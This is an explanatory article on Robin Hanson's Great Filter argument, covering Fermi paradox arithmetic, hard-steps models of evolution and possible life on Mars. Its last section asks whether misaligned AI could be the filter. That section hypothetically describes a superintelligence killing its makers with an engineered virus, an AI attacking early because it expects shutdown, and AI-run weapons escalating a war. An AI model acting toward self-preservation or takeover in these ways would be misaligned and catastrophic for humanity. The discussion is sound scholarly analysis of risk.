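# Robin Hanson's Great Filter argument and its bearing on AI risk

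## What is the Great Filter, and how does Hanson argue for it?

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for everything that makes a lifeless star system unlikely to produce a civilization that spreads visibly across the stars. Hanson inferred it from the Fermi paradox: the universe holds a vast number of stars, many far older than the Sun, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilization. Astronomers also call this the Great Silence.

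Hanson developed the argument in public. In *The Great Filter*, an August 1996 message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, Hanson (1996) apologized for changing the online draft so much in its first week that any ten readers had probably read ten different versions. The final text, Hanson (1998), *The Great Filter*, is dated 15 September 1998 and subtitled "Are We Almost Past It?" If something stops nearly all dead matter from becoming an expanding civilization, humanity has already passed part of that obstacle, and Hanson wanted to know how much.

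### From competitive life to an empty sky

Hanson's argument starts from the observation that life on Earth has filled every niche its abilities opened to it, and that people have done the same with new territory. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, Europeans went instead. A handful of pioneers is enough, because if they thrive in an empty niche, their descendants will fill it even if no one else cares. Hanson expects the same pattern in space, where some members of any society that lets them act on different views will settle other planets, then other stars, then other galaxies.

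Hanson calls it wishful thinking to explain the silence by supposing that advanced civilizations prefer to stay at home. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that any civilization that survives its own weapons must first lose its taste for territory, and Michael Papagiannis thought that only those that give up material growth will last. But to explain the silence, practically every civilization would have to change in this way, and permanently. It probably takes only one dissenter to start an expansion. Even people who retreat into virtual worlds will want more hardware to run them on, as Hanson (1996) told a correspondent on the mailing list. However, in the Overcoming Bias post *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson imagines a world government that stops anyone from leaving for as long as life survives, because it fears that its own colonists will one day outgrow it. He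 thinks this unlikely, but not obviously less likely than a disaster that kills all life on Earth.

A better version of the objection explains why surviving civilizations might grow slowly. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) describe a "sustainability solution" in *The Great Filter*, a review that came out of an astronomy symposium. Civilizations that grow exponentially across a galaxy overextend themselves and collapse before anyone can detect them, so only slow growers remain. They estimate that continued exponential growth in Earth's energy use would, within about a century, require the equivalent of solar panels on more than 20 percent of the land, while a stable population could live well on less than 10 percent. But even slow growth becomes enormous over long enough periods. Hanson argues that a million years of population growth at historic rates would overwhelm the physical limits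 of the observable universe. The rate in his essay, anything above 0.001 percent a year, is too low for this, since it multiplies a population only about 22,000-fold in a million years. At 0.1 percent, the factor is more than 400 digits long. To explain the silence, growth would have to stop early almost everywhere.

Expansion also has to be physically possible. Hanson judged that a rich enough society could already nearly build slow, self-sufficient starships, and that self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might travel between stars within a few centuries. He estimated a better than one in a thousand chance that our descendants would start expanding at near the speed of light within a million years.

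If interstellar travel is impossible, perhaps because the space between the stars is harsher than we realize, civilizations could survive but remain in their home systems, which would explain the silence. Hanson accepts this as a real alternative, and adds that even a low speed limit on travel would shrink the filter that needs explaining. According to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI Part VI*, Sagan and Newman similarly argued in 1981 that alien probes may not have reached Earth yet because such journeys take so much time and energy. Slow travel explains the absence of probes from other galaxies better than the absence of probes from our own. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a probe traveling at one percent of the speed of light would cross it in about ten million years, and the galaxy is more than a thousand times older than that.

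Hanson next claims that expansion would be visible, because colonists rearrange places to suit themselves. A small amount of nuclear waste in a star visibly changes its spectrum, and a swarm of solar collectors would change the star's colour and brightness. Hanson estimates that more advanced settlers might enclose stars or take them apart well within a million years of arriving.

This is probably the premise most open to attack. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that an automated civilization would rationally spread slowly and quietly, in which case an empty-looking sky would be much weaker evidence that no such civilizations exist. Hanson listed a similar possibility in 1998, but with a demanding condition. The structures that make best use of a star's resources would almost always have to look natural, because even a few conspicuous exceptions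 would reveal the civilizations that built them.

As far as anyone can tell, there are no such exceptions. Jupiter is intact, and astronomers have had great success explaining stars and galaxies as dead matter obeying simple physics.

Critics reply that the search has barely begun, and for radio signals they have a point. Carmona (2026), in *Cellular Cosmic Isolation*, describes a survey by the Breakthrough Listen project as its most comprehensive yet, but it covered a tiny sample of 97 nearby galaxies, between 1 and 11 gigahertz, with no compelling result. But Hanson's argument does not depend on such surveys. As Wilman and colleagues answer, the last step on Hanson's path is a colonization explosion, which we would have detected by now. If light from an expansion at close to the speed of light had reached us, the colonists would be close behind it. The most important observation is therefore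 that nobody has colonized the solar system.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) distinguishes "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, from "quiet" aliens, who don't do at least one of these things. The lack of visible signs of aliens is direct evidence only about loud ones, so the Great Filter argument allows for many quiet ones.

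The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball put forward in 1973, proposes that loud civilizations may be all around us and have set our neighbourhood aside as a nature reserve. Hanson finds it easy to believe in a few reserves. But our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so the reserve would have to include nearly everything we can see, and its managers would have to stop everyone who wanted to take land there. They would also have to silence every renegade broadcaster, when the energy of a single star might power a signal detectable across the entire universe. Hanson describes this scenario mainly to show how much one must assume to explain the silence by social causes alone.

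### The arithmetic

Let N be the number of stars whose history we can see, p the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand visibly. The expected number of visible expansions is then Npq.

If expansions start independently of one another, the chance of seeing none at all is about e^(−Npq). That comes to 37 percent when the expected number is one, 5 percent when it is three, and about 1 in 22,000 when it is ten. We see none, so Npq is very probably not much more than 1. Hanson reaches the same limit in different notation, by adding up the chances over all the regions from which an expansion could have reached us. With about 10^22 stars in view, p × q cannot be much above 10^-22. (Hanson's main text has "billion trillion stars", which is 10^21, and a later post has 10^20. The difference hardly matters next to the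 size of the exponent.)

The silence limits only the product of p and q. A very small p means an early filter, which is behind us, and a very small q means a late filter, which is still ahead. If a civilization like ours arises once per galaxy of a hundred billion stars, p is 10^-11, and q must be about 10^-11 or less. If q is instead Hanson's one in a thousand, p can be no more than about 10^-19, far below what optimistic estimates of life in the universe assume. Under the heading "Someone's Story is Wrong", Hanson argues that the optimists about biology and the optimists about our future cannot both be right.

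Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have questioned whether the Fermi paradox is a paradox at all. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains their point with a coin toss in which God makes ten billion alien civilizations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, yet an empty sky should surprise nobody. Likewise, if our estimates of p are uncertain enough, the absence of visible aliens is unsurprising. This doesn't change the limit on Npq, because that limit comes from what we observe and not from prior guesses.

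### Many steps, not one

Hanson divides the path from dead matter to visible expansion into nine stages, and notes that the list is incomplete:

1. The right star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells, such as bacteria
4. More complex single cells
5. Sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
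9. A "colonization explosion", which is the visible expansion itself

In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson's Great Filter is the "sum total of all the obstacles", and a series of moderately unlikely steps can be as hard to pass as one nearly impossible step. Many accounts focus instead on a single step. LessWrong's *Great Filter* describes a developmental step so difficult that it filters out nearly all civilizations. Wilman and colleagues also begin with one extremely improbable step, though they allow in their conclusions that there may be several of comparable difficulty.

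The 1998 essay contains such a budget. Hanson estimates from the fossil record that our ancestors passed roughly seven to nine hard steps, meaning trial-and-error steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. These steps are counted separately from the nine stages, since one stage may contain several hard steps and the star system is not a trial-and-error step. If there were nine hard steps, each with an expected waiting time of 30 billion years, and life on Earth had about 0.3 billion years for each, the chance of getting through any one in that time would be about 0.3/30, or one percent.

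Two more steps allow only a single attempt. The planet and star have to be suitable at the outset, and the civilization at the far end has to avoid wrecking its prospects. Hanson gives each of these one percent as well. The total is

(1/100)^11 = 10^-22,

which is the entire filter. In the notation above, p is 10^-20 and q is 10^-2.

The last factor is a one percent chance that humanity avoids both destroying itself soon and permanently banning colonization. So even a budget that puts ten of the eleven factors in the past leaves us with a 99 percent chance of failure. Hanson got this figure by dividing the filter evenly, not from any study of war or ecology, and he says the real division may be uneven.

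Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, generalized this worry. We can see more than 10^20 stars and no visible expansion from any of them, so the filter is at least a factor of 10^20. Counting factors of ten, a tenth of that filter is 10^2. If that tenth lies ahead of us, our chance of starting a visible expansion is below one percent. If a quarter lies ahead, the chance is one in 100,000, and if half does, it is one in ten billion. If all of it lies ahead, the chance is one in 10^20, a prospect that Hanson (1996) had called "truly terrifying". Failing to expand need not mean extinction, since a civilization could survive comfortably but always stop its would-be colonists.

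### Where Hanson puts most of the filter

Despite these figures, Hanson does not think we are probably doomed. One reason is that familiar disasters would not stop nearly every civilization. The EA Forum entry quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that global warming might ruin nine civilizations in ten but surely not 999,999,999 in a billion. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would account for only six of the 22 factors of ten.

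Hanson guesses that most of the filter lies in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, because he thinks we understand those steps least. This reasoning is in slight tension with a warning near the end of the same essay against attributing miracles to whatever we do not understand. But the guess has some independent support. Many biologists expect the evolution of tool-using intelligence from dead matter to be hard, and they point out that human-scale tool use has evolved only once. In 2010 Hanson still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter is in our past, perhaps at the origin of life, but he added in the Overcoming Bias post, "I'm not willing to bet our future on that."

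Looking back after a quarter of a century, Wilman and colleagues still find the concept valuable, largely because it is so simple, tracing a single path from the first cells to the dangers of the present. They are less sure that there is only one path. Evolution may have many other branches that never lead towards interstellar travel, and those branches may themselves be the filter, diverting life without destroying it. They also find "filter" an odd word for Hanson's account, in which nothing blocks the way and the hard steps typically just take much longer than the age of the universe.

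Only observation can settle how much of the filter lies in our past and how much in our future. Hanson favors the origin of single-cell life as the improbable step. If he is right, we should not expect to find life that arose independently anywhere within billions of light years. A fossil of such life on Mars would be strong evidence against his view, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless.

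## Why would evidence that life starts easily be bad news?

The silence limits only the product of p and q, so evidence for a higher p lowers the upper limit on q. If biologists discovered that p is 10^-12 rather than the 10^-20 in Hanson's even budget, our chance of expanding visibly would fall from one percent to at most one in ten billion.

The origin of life is only one factor in p, so an easy origin would not have this effect by itself. The even budget has eleven factors of one in a hundred. If life starts wherever it can, the other ten have to account for the whole 10^-22, so each falls to about one in 158, and our own chance falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. That is only mildly bad news, but an easy origin is much worse news for anyone who thinks, as Hanson does, that the origin of life may hold most of the filter. Many factors of ten would then have to come from other steps,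 and some of those may lie ahead of us.

### Why life's early start on Earth proves little

Life's early appearance on Earth is limited evidence that life starts easily, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet where it failed to start. Many people still conclude that it starts easily. Carl Sagan wrote in 1995, "As soon as conditions permit, up it pops," since life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet could support it.

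In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) compared treating life on Earth as evidence that life is common to a mistake a farmer might make. The farmer wants to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, so he sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for a rat, the catch is no evidence either way. Similarly, the first inhabited planet we examine is bound to be our own, whether life is common or rare. A second inhabited planet would be evidence that life is common, because our existence doesn't depend on it.

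The same bias affects the date life began. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only where life started early enough to leave enough time. Hanson shows how strong this kind of effect can be with an example about locks. You have one hour to open five combination locks, in order, by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial than the last.

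| Dials | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

You would succeed in only about one attempt in ten thousand. When you did, the fifth lock would take no longer than the fourth, although it is ten times harder. On average, another 0.24 hours would be left over. Someone who saw only the successes could tell that the first two locks were easy, but not how hard the last two were.

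This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in any one minute of the hour as in any other. Every way of dividing the hour among the hard locks and the time left over is therefore about equally likely. With n hard steps and a total time T, there are n + 1 such pieces, and each is T/(n + 1) long on average. The chance of completing all the steps is about

T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ),

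where the a's are the expected times of the separate steps. Their difficulty determines how rarely anyone succeeds, but has no effect on the timetable of a success. The chance also grows as T^n, so with six hard steps, twice as much time makes success 64 times as likely.

Carter's 1983 model already included the T^n law, and it put the average arrival of intelligence at n/(n + 1) of the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) credits Hanson's 1998 paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, with applying the model to the steps in between. According to *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the result from a single fixed path to any branching tree of possible paths, while warning against relying too much on simple models.

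### Counting the hard steps

Carter noticed that evolution on Earth took about four billion years to produce us, while the Sun burns steadily for about ten billion, and that nothing in biology obviously ties the two numbers together. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than it did here, we should probably have arrived when the Sun was young. If it usually takes far longer, only the luckiest planets produce it, and most of those will have used up a good part of their habitable time, as Earth has. Carter inferred that there were one or two hard steps. The estimate later rose to five or six because, in newer climate models, Earth stays habitable for only about another billion years.

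Hanson's seven to nine hard steps, at about 0.3 billion years each, imply that Earth should have about 0.3 billion habitable years left. Recent estimates are several times longer. If the remaining time follows a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of about 0.3 billion years, as the model implies, there was only about a 3 percent chance that it would be at least 1.1 billion years. This counts against Hanson's first version, but not against hard steps in general.

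*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, which Hanson wrote with three colleagues, recalculates the number of hard steps, n, from how long life took to appear and how much longer Earth will stay habitable. They put Earth's total habitable time at 5.4 billion years, so each duration should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years remaining imply about 4 hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years before life appeared imply about 12. The second figure is very uncertain, since plausible dates for the first life give anything from 6 to 26. They use six as a cautious middle estimate. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, Watson estimates fewer than ten, with a best guess of four.

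This disagreement is unsurprising. Even if the model is right, individual gaps vary by nearly as much as their average length, so one or two of them can't determine the number of steps. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, with a cell needing to acquire several rare mutations within a lifetime, and they have confirmed the power law it predicts. But that doesn't establish whether the model fits the history of life on Earth.

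### Could there be no hard steps at all?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why humans would then have appeared so late. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth historians can suggest many reasons.

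Their main example is oxygen. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere held almost none, which ruled out animals and most likely complex cells too. People need more than half of today's level to survive for long, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need nearly 90 percent of today's level. Each step may therefore have come fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and humans may have appeared late because the conditions we need arose late.

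They also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. It may not have happened again because the first occurrence filled the niche or destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen-producing microbes, for instance, ended the oxygen-free conditions in which life began. The step may also have happened earlier and left no trace. One lineage of amoeba acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did, and biologists know of only three such species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that such structures had been acquired a second time.

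Mills and colleagues propose an alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it. Their alternative implies that atmospheres transformed by life should be common on planets like Earth, which astronomers can test with telescopes.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the environment to change. But the gaps between the great changes in Earth's history are roughly equal, and about as long as the time Earth has left, which he says would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. This is some evidence for hard steps, but probably less than he suggests, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average, and he and Watson had both already used even spacing as one of the tests for choosing the hard steps.

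Hanson's other objection is stronger. If the steps up to our stage are all easy, we should see signs of other civilizations. Mills and colleagues could attribute the difficulty to Earth's starting conditions, such as its mass and composition, which they agree may matter. But in the published version of their paper, they also predict that signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If they are right, then unless such planets are extraordinarily rare, p is large and something after our stage must stop nearly every civilization from expanding, which would make our own future look very bleak.

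Mills and colleagues do not accept this conclusion. They give the common reply that the search for alien signals has covered very little so far, but that doesn't explain why aliens haven't colonized the solar system.

### How much the early date is worth

Suppose there were six hard steps in 5.4 billion years and the origin of life was the first. The chance of completing it within 0.4 billion years is about 37 percent. An easy origin would make such an early start almost certain. So the early start favors an easy origin, but by less than three to one.

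Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, finds better odds. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) Kipping, an astronomer, compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly, relative to Earth's habitable lifetime, with the hypothesis that it starts slowly, and allows for the fact that we could not be here unless intelligence had time to evolve. The answer depends on the date of the earliest evidence for life:

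- Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of a quick start.
- Carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago, which are harder to interpret, give about 9 to 1.
- A recent genetic estimate puts the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, and this gives 13 to 1.

Statisticians usually call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and Kipping's figure is higher than that however long Earth remains habitable. Even if life began on Mars and then traveled here, the odds are about 9 or 10 to 1.

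Kipping says that the date of 4.2 billion years is new and may not hold up, and that conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare. The odds also depend on how many hard steps came later, because Kipping's model treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single random step. The more hard steps there were, the earlier life had to begin for us to exist. If there were five after the origin of life, the same calculation gives odds of only about 5 to 1.

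These odds also have to be combined with one's prior beliefs. If you thought there was one chance in a million that life starts easily, 13-to-1 evidence for it raises that only to about 13 in a million. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had already found that prior assumptions largely determine the answer, and that an early start is consistent with an arbitrarily small chance of life. They concluded that finding a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily.

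### A second origin

Carter's mousetrap problem does not apply to evidence from Mars, since we would be here whether or not anything had ever lived there. Bostrom argues in *Where Are They?* (2008) that if life began independently twice in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy. In that case, the origin of life could not be the main part of the filter.

To see how much this should change our minds, suppose that a single step makes up nearly all of the filter and that we start with the beliefs in the second column below. Suppose also that the chance of finding microbes of independent origin on Mars is 30 percent if life starts easily, and almost zero if the origin of life is the filter.

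| Where the filter lies | Before the discovery | Chance of the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A later biological step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A future step | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled so that its values add up to one. The probability that the filter lies ahead doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4. The 30 percent cancels out, so any other figure would give the same answer as long as it was the same in both rows.

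Finding that Mars is lifeless would be good news, but much less informative than finding life there. Even if life starts easily, Mars would be lifeless 70 percent of the time, so the probability of a future filter would fall only from 0.2 to about 0.16.

Finding more complex life would be worse news, because it would make more of the steps behind us less likely to contain the filter. If two thirds of the probability in the middle row is on steps leading to many-celled organisms, finding fossils of such organisms that evolved independently would raise the probability of a future filter to 0.67. Bostrom thinks that finding something like a vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover." Hanson applies the same reasoning to radio signals. A message from another civilization would show that others reach our stage, and the closer its source, the worse our prospects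 would look.

But all of this holds only if the life began independently of ours. Asteroid impacts knock rocks off planets, and microbes may have traveled inside them between Mars and Earth. Carter takes seriously the idea that our own ancestors began on Mars, which would have given the first hard step more time. If Martian microbes turned out to be our relatives, we would still know of only one origin, and the figures in the table would hardly change. Hanson adds that even separate origins would be weaker evidence that life starts easily if the two young planets had shared some unusual environment.

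Verendel and Häggström, in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, tested Hanson's and Bostrom's claim with a Bayesian analysis and found that the answer depends critically on the choice of prior, the probabilities assigned before the discovery. The table can illustrate this. If you began 93 percent sure that the filter was a later biological step, with 5 percent on the origin of life and 2 percent on the future, finding independent microbes would raise the probability of a future filter only to 2.1 percent. The discovery is alarming mainly to people who had explained the silence by assuming that life rarely starts.

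### The evidence from Mars

The strongest candidate so far is Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in an ancient Martian river channel in 2024. It contains organic carbon and small mineral "leopard spots". On Earth, microbes can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but, according to Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026), scientists cannot rule out a non-biological cause. In September 2025, NASA announced the result as a potential biosignature, meaning a feature that life might have produced, rather than as a detection of life.

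The case became somewhat stronger in June 2026. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that the rover's data confirm that the same rock formation contains large, complex carbon molecules. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, describes hundreds of detections in two mudstones, the most robust evidence yet of organic material in Jezero crater, where the rover is working. However, such molecules can also form without life, and Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that only samples brought back to Earth can show whether life produced these.

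Even clear evidence that microbes once lived at Cheyava Falls would not be enough to change estimates of where the Great Filter lies. Scientists would also have to show that those microbes were unrelated to life on Earth, and mineral spots and ancient carbon may not preserve enough detail to do that.

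## Could misaligned AI be the Great Filter?

If life starts easily, something may stop nearly every civilization that reaches our stage from expanding. One candidate is misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Any civilization that builds computers might later build one, and it could kill everyone at once.

Hara Ra linked the filter to AI in September 1996, soon after Hanson posted about the essay on a mailing list to which both belonged. Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, because AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems, or "the whole thing comes down." Hanson answered that if the filter did lie ahead, we should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios."

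### Garrett's argument from timing

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024), an astronomer, compares how soon two technologies could arrive. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could come within a few decades. A settlement on another planet that could survive without Earth may take many decades or even centuries, because space travel faces limits on energy and materials that hardly affect software. Garrett expects every technical civilization to develop the two in this order, so each would face its most dangerous invention while everyone still lived on one planet. A species on several planets might lose one and learn from the mistake.

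The disaster could come before or after superintelligence. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and decisions too fast for anyone to control could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. If a civilization survives that stage, a superintelligence may come to regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

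Garrett concludes that technical civilizations typically last 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he suggests less than 100 years. He counts from 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive.

Garrett then uses the Drake equation to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy are transmitting now. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction that produce a transmitting civilization and by the number of years each civilization transmits. The astronomical factors come to about 0.1 suitable planets a year, and Garrett adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that such a planet produces life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilizations is then about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, or one or two if they last 100 to 200 years. With so few, radio telescopes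 that see only a small patch of sky at a time would probably find nothing.

This explains the lack of radio signals, but it makes the lack of visible expansion harder to explain. The same figures imply that a new civilization arises in our galaxy about once a century, or about a hundred million times in ten billion years, and AI would need to have stopped all of them from spreading. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller than the optimistic 0.1. If they are right, the galaxy could be quiet even if civilizations lasted for millions of years, and AI may not be needed to explain the silence. Wilman and colleagues also point out that any other threat that ended civilizations this quickly could have much the same effect.

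### Where are the machines?

The main objection to Garrett's argument is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist, and could build probes, spread to other stars and use their resources. Blaming AI for the absence of visible aliens therefore leaves unexplained why we see no sign of their machines.

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, made this objection in 2010. A couple of years later, Gregory Lewis made it again in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Lewis had noticed Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." One reader replied that this had always been the standard view among people at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. Hanson and Anders Sandberg raised the objection again in an exchange in June 2026.

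Hanson already counted machine intelligences among the likely colonizers in 1998. He also wrote that an ecological collapse could stop a civilization only before it developed machine intelligence, because afterward the civilization would no longer depend on its biology. On this view, AI is one way a civilization could get past the filter.

Garrett accepts much of this. He writes that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy despite the long journeys and harsh conditions. That ability also weakens his case for settling other planets. A colony on Mars might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but it would offer much less protection against an AI that can cross space more easily than its makers.

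Visible expansion can still happen after a species ends, so we distinguish two cases. An expanding AI displaces its makers and then expands visibly itself. A silent catastrophe ends a civilization and leaves no successor, biological or machine, that expands visibly.

| Outcome | Do the makers survive? | Does anything expand visibly? | Part of the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers expand, with or without AI | Yes | Yes | No |
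| Expanding AI | No | Yes | No |
| Silent catastrophe | No | No | Yes |
| The civilization stays at home for good | Yes | No | Yes |

An AI that expands into space may be as bad for the civilization that built it as a catastrophe that leaves no trace visible from afar, but only the catastrophe helps explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

AI could account for most of the filter only if nearly every civilization lost control of its AI or died in a war fought using it, and nearly every AI that outlived its makers stayed silent. A civilization that kept control of its AI and survived could itself expand.

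Very few AIs would have to expand for their probes to fill much of the universe. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a calculation by Kipping of how many self-replicating probe launches it would take to fill half the universe by now. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and the first ones set out 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch for every 240,000 galaxies, or every 24 quadrillion stars, is enough. Garrett's optimistic figures imply roughly one civilization, past or present, for every thousand stars. If those figures held everywhere, one expanding AI for every 24 trillion civilizations would be enough.

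### Could the machines die too?

The simplest route to a silent catastrophe is for AI to kill everyone before it can survive without people. Today's AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. If AI-controlled weapons started a war that killed everybody, the computers would soon stop too. This is physically plausible, and the AI would not have to be misaligned, because it might be doing exactly what rival governments had told it to do.

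But a war has to be extremely thorough to count as a filter. A few thousand survivors or their descendants could rebuild quickly by astronomical standards and then try again. Even if only one world in a million escaped, as in Hanson's extreme case, about a hundred of Garrett's hundred million civilizations would get through.

The second possibility is a hasty takeover. A misaligned AI might attack its makers too early, perhaps because it expected them to shut it down, and then find that it could not keep its own hardware running. This could happen, but only with an AI in a fairly narrow range of ability. The AI must be able to kill everyone, but if it could also run a power station afterwards, or see that it should wait, it would probably survive.

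An AI might also last for some time and then break down. In a comment on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), Alexey Turchin objected that such an AI may have built self-replicating probes before it failed. For this kind of breakdown to explain the Great Filter, nearly every such AI would have to fail before its first successful launch.

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton considers two explanations for the paradox. The first is that AI is the filter. Walton thinks the most reasonable version of this is that the arrival of superintelligence kills the machines along with their makers. The second is that we are the first civilization in the galaxy to get this far, which Walton finds increasingly plausible because Earth looks more and more unusual.

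### Could the machines stay quiet?

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that the machines might survive but have no wish to expand. They argue that natural selection made living things competitive but will not shape the machines that come after us. Those machines could last for a billion years, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives."

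Walton replies that selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, if some copies do better than others. Software already varies, and developers keep the versions they prefer. An AI that spread to other stars could not keep its distant copies identical, because messages between them would take years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials. Only an AI that never expanded could avoid this kind of evolution.

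This reply doesn't show that every AI will expand. An AI that never copied itself might stay in its home solar system indefinitely. Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested one that cares only about stimulating its own reward signal, which it could do without leaving. But even that AI would have some reason to protect the signal from accidents and rivals, and more resources would help it do so. It would also be odd for an AI to kill its makers, presumably because they were in its way or had something it could use, and then take no interest in the rest of the galaxy. It is easy to imagine one such AI, but misaligned AI could be the Great Filter only if practically all of them behaved this way.

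The astronomer Sergey Popov offers a different reason why civilizations might stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes his May 2026 article as arguing that civilizations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand major decisions to AI. If the motives for a galactic empire are mainly prestige and romance, a rational AI will see no point in building one. The civilization would then stay at home without anyone having to die.

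Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* agrees about prestige but not about the conclusion. It argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that any AI that wants something to last has a reason to keep a backup around another star. The backup is worthwhile whenever the expected loss it prevents outweighs the resources it needs, and it needs few. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun receives in about nine hours. An AI would decline only if it saw no risk at home or placed no value on the distant future. Some might, but Ivliev thinks it very unlikely that all would.

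Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes that use little power and spend most of their time dormant. An AI that killed its makers and then spread in this way would fit what astronomers observe. But even slow probes should have reached our neighbourhood long ago. Nobody has found any, although the search for small objects on the Moon and among the asteroids has hardly begun. Ivliev concludes that old civilizations able to send such probes probably never arose near enough to reach us. If so, the filter comes before the stage at which AI could run its own industry in space.

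### Independent failures and a shared cause

Each of these escapes might happen sometimes. The trouble comes when several civilizations all have to take one of them. In the June 2026 exchange, illustrative chances of 20, 5 and 2 percent for different ways of falling silent added up to 27 percent for a single civilization. If ten civilizations face those odds independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is

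0.27^10 ≈ 0.000002,

or about 2 in a million. More pessimistic figures don't help for long. If each civilization had a 90 percent chance of falling silent, ten of them would all do so about 35 percent of the time, but a hundred would do so less than once in 30,000 times. With a hundred million civilizations, each would need to have a chance of expanding of no more than about one in a hundred million.

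The best reply is that the civilizations may not be independent. Suppose we give a 5 percent chance to some single fact about the world that silences every AI. The chance that n civilizations all stay silent is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.27^n.

The second term quickly approaches zero as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the probability of silence stays at or above 5 percent however many civilizations there are.

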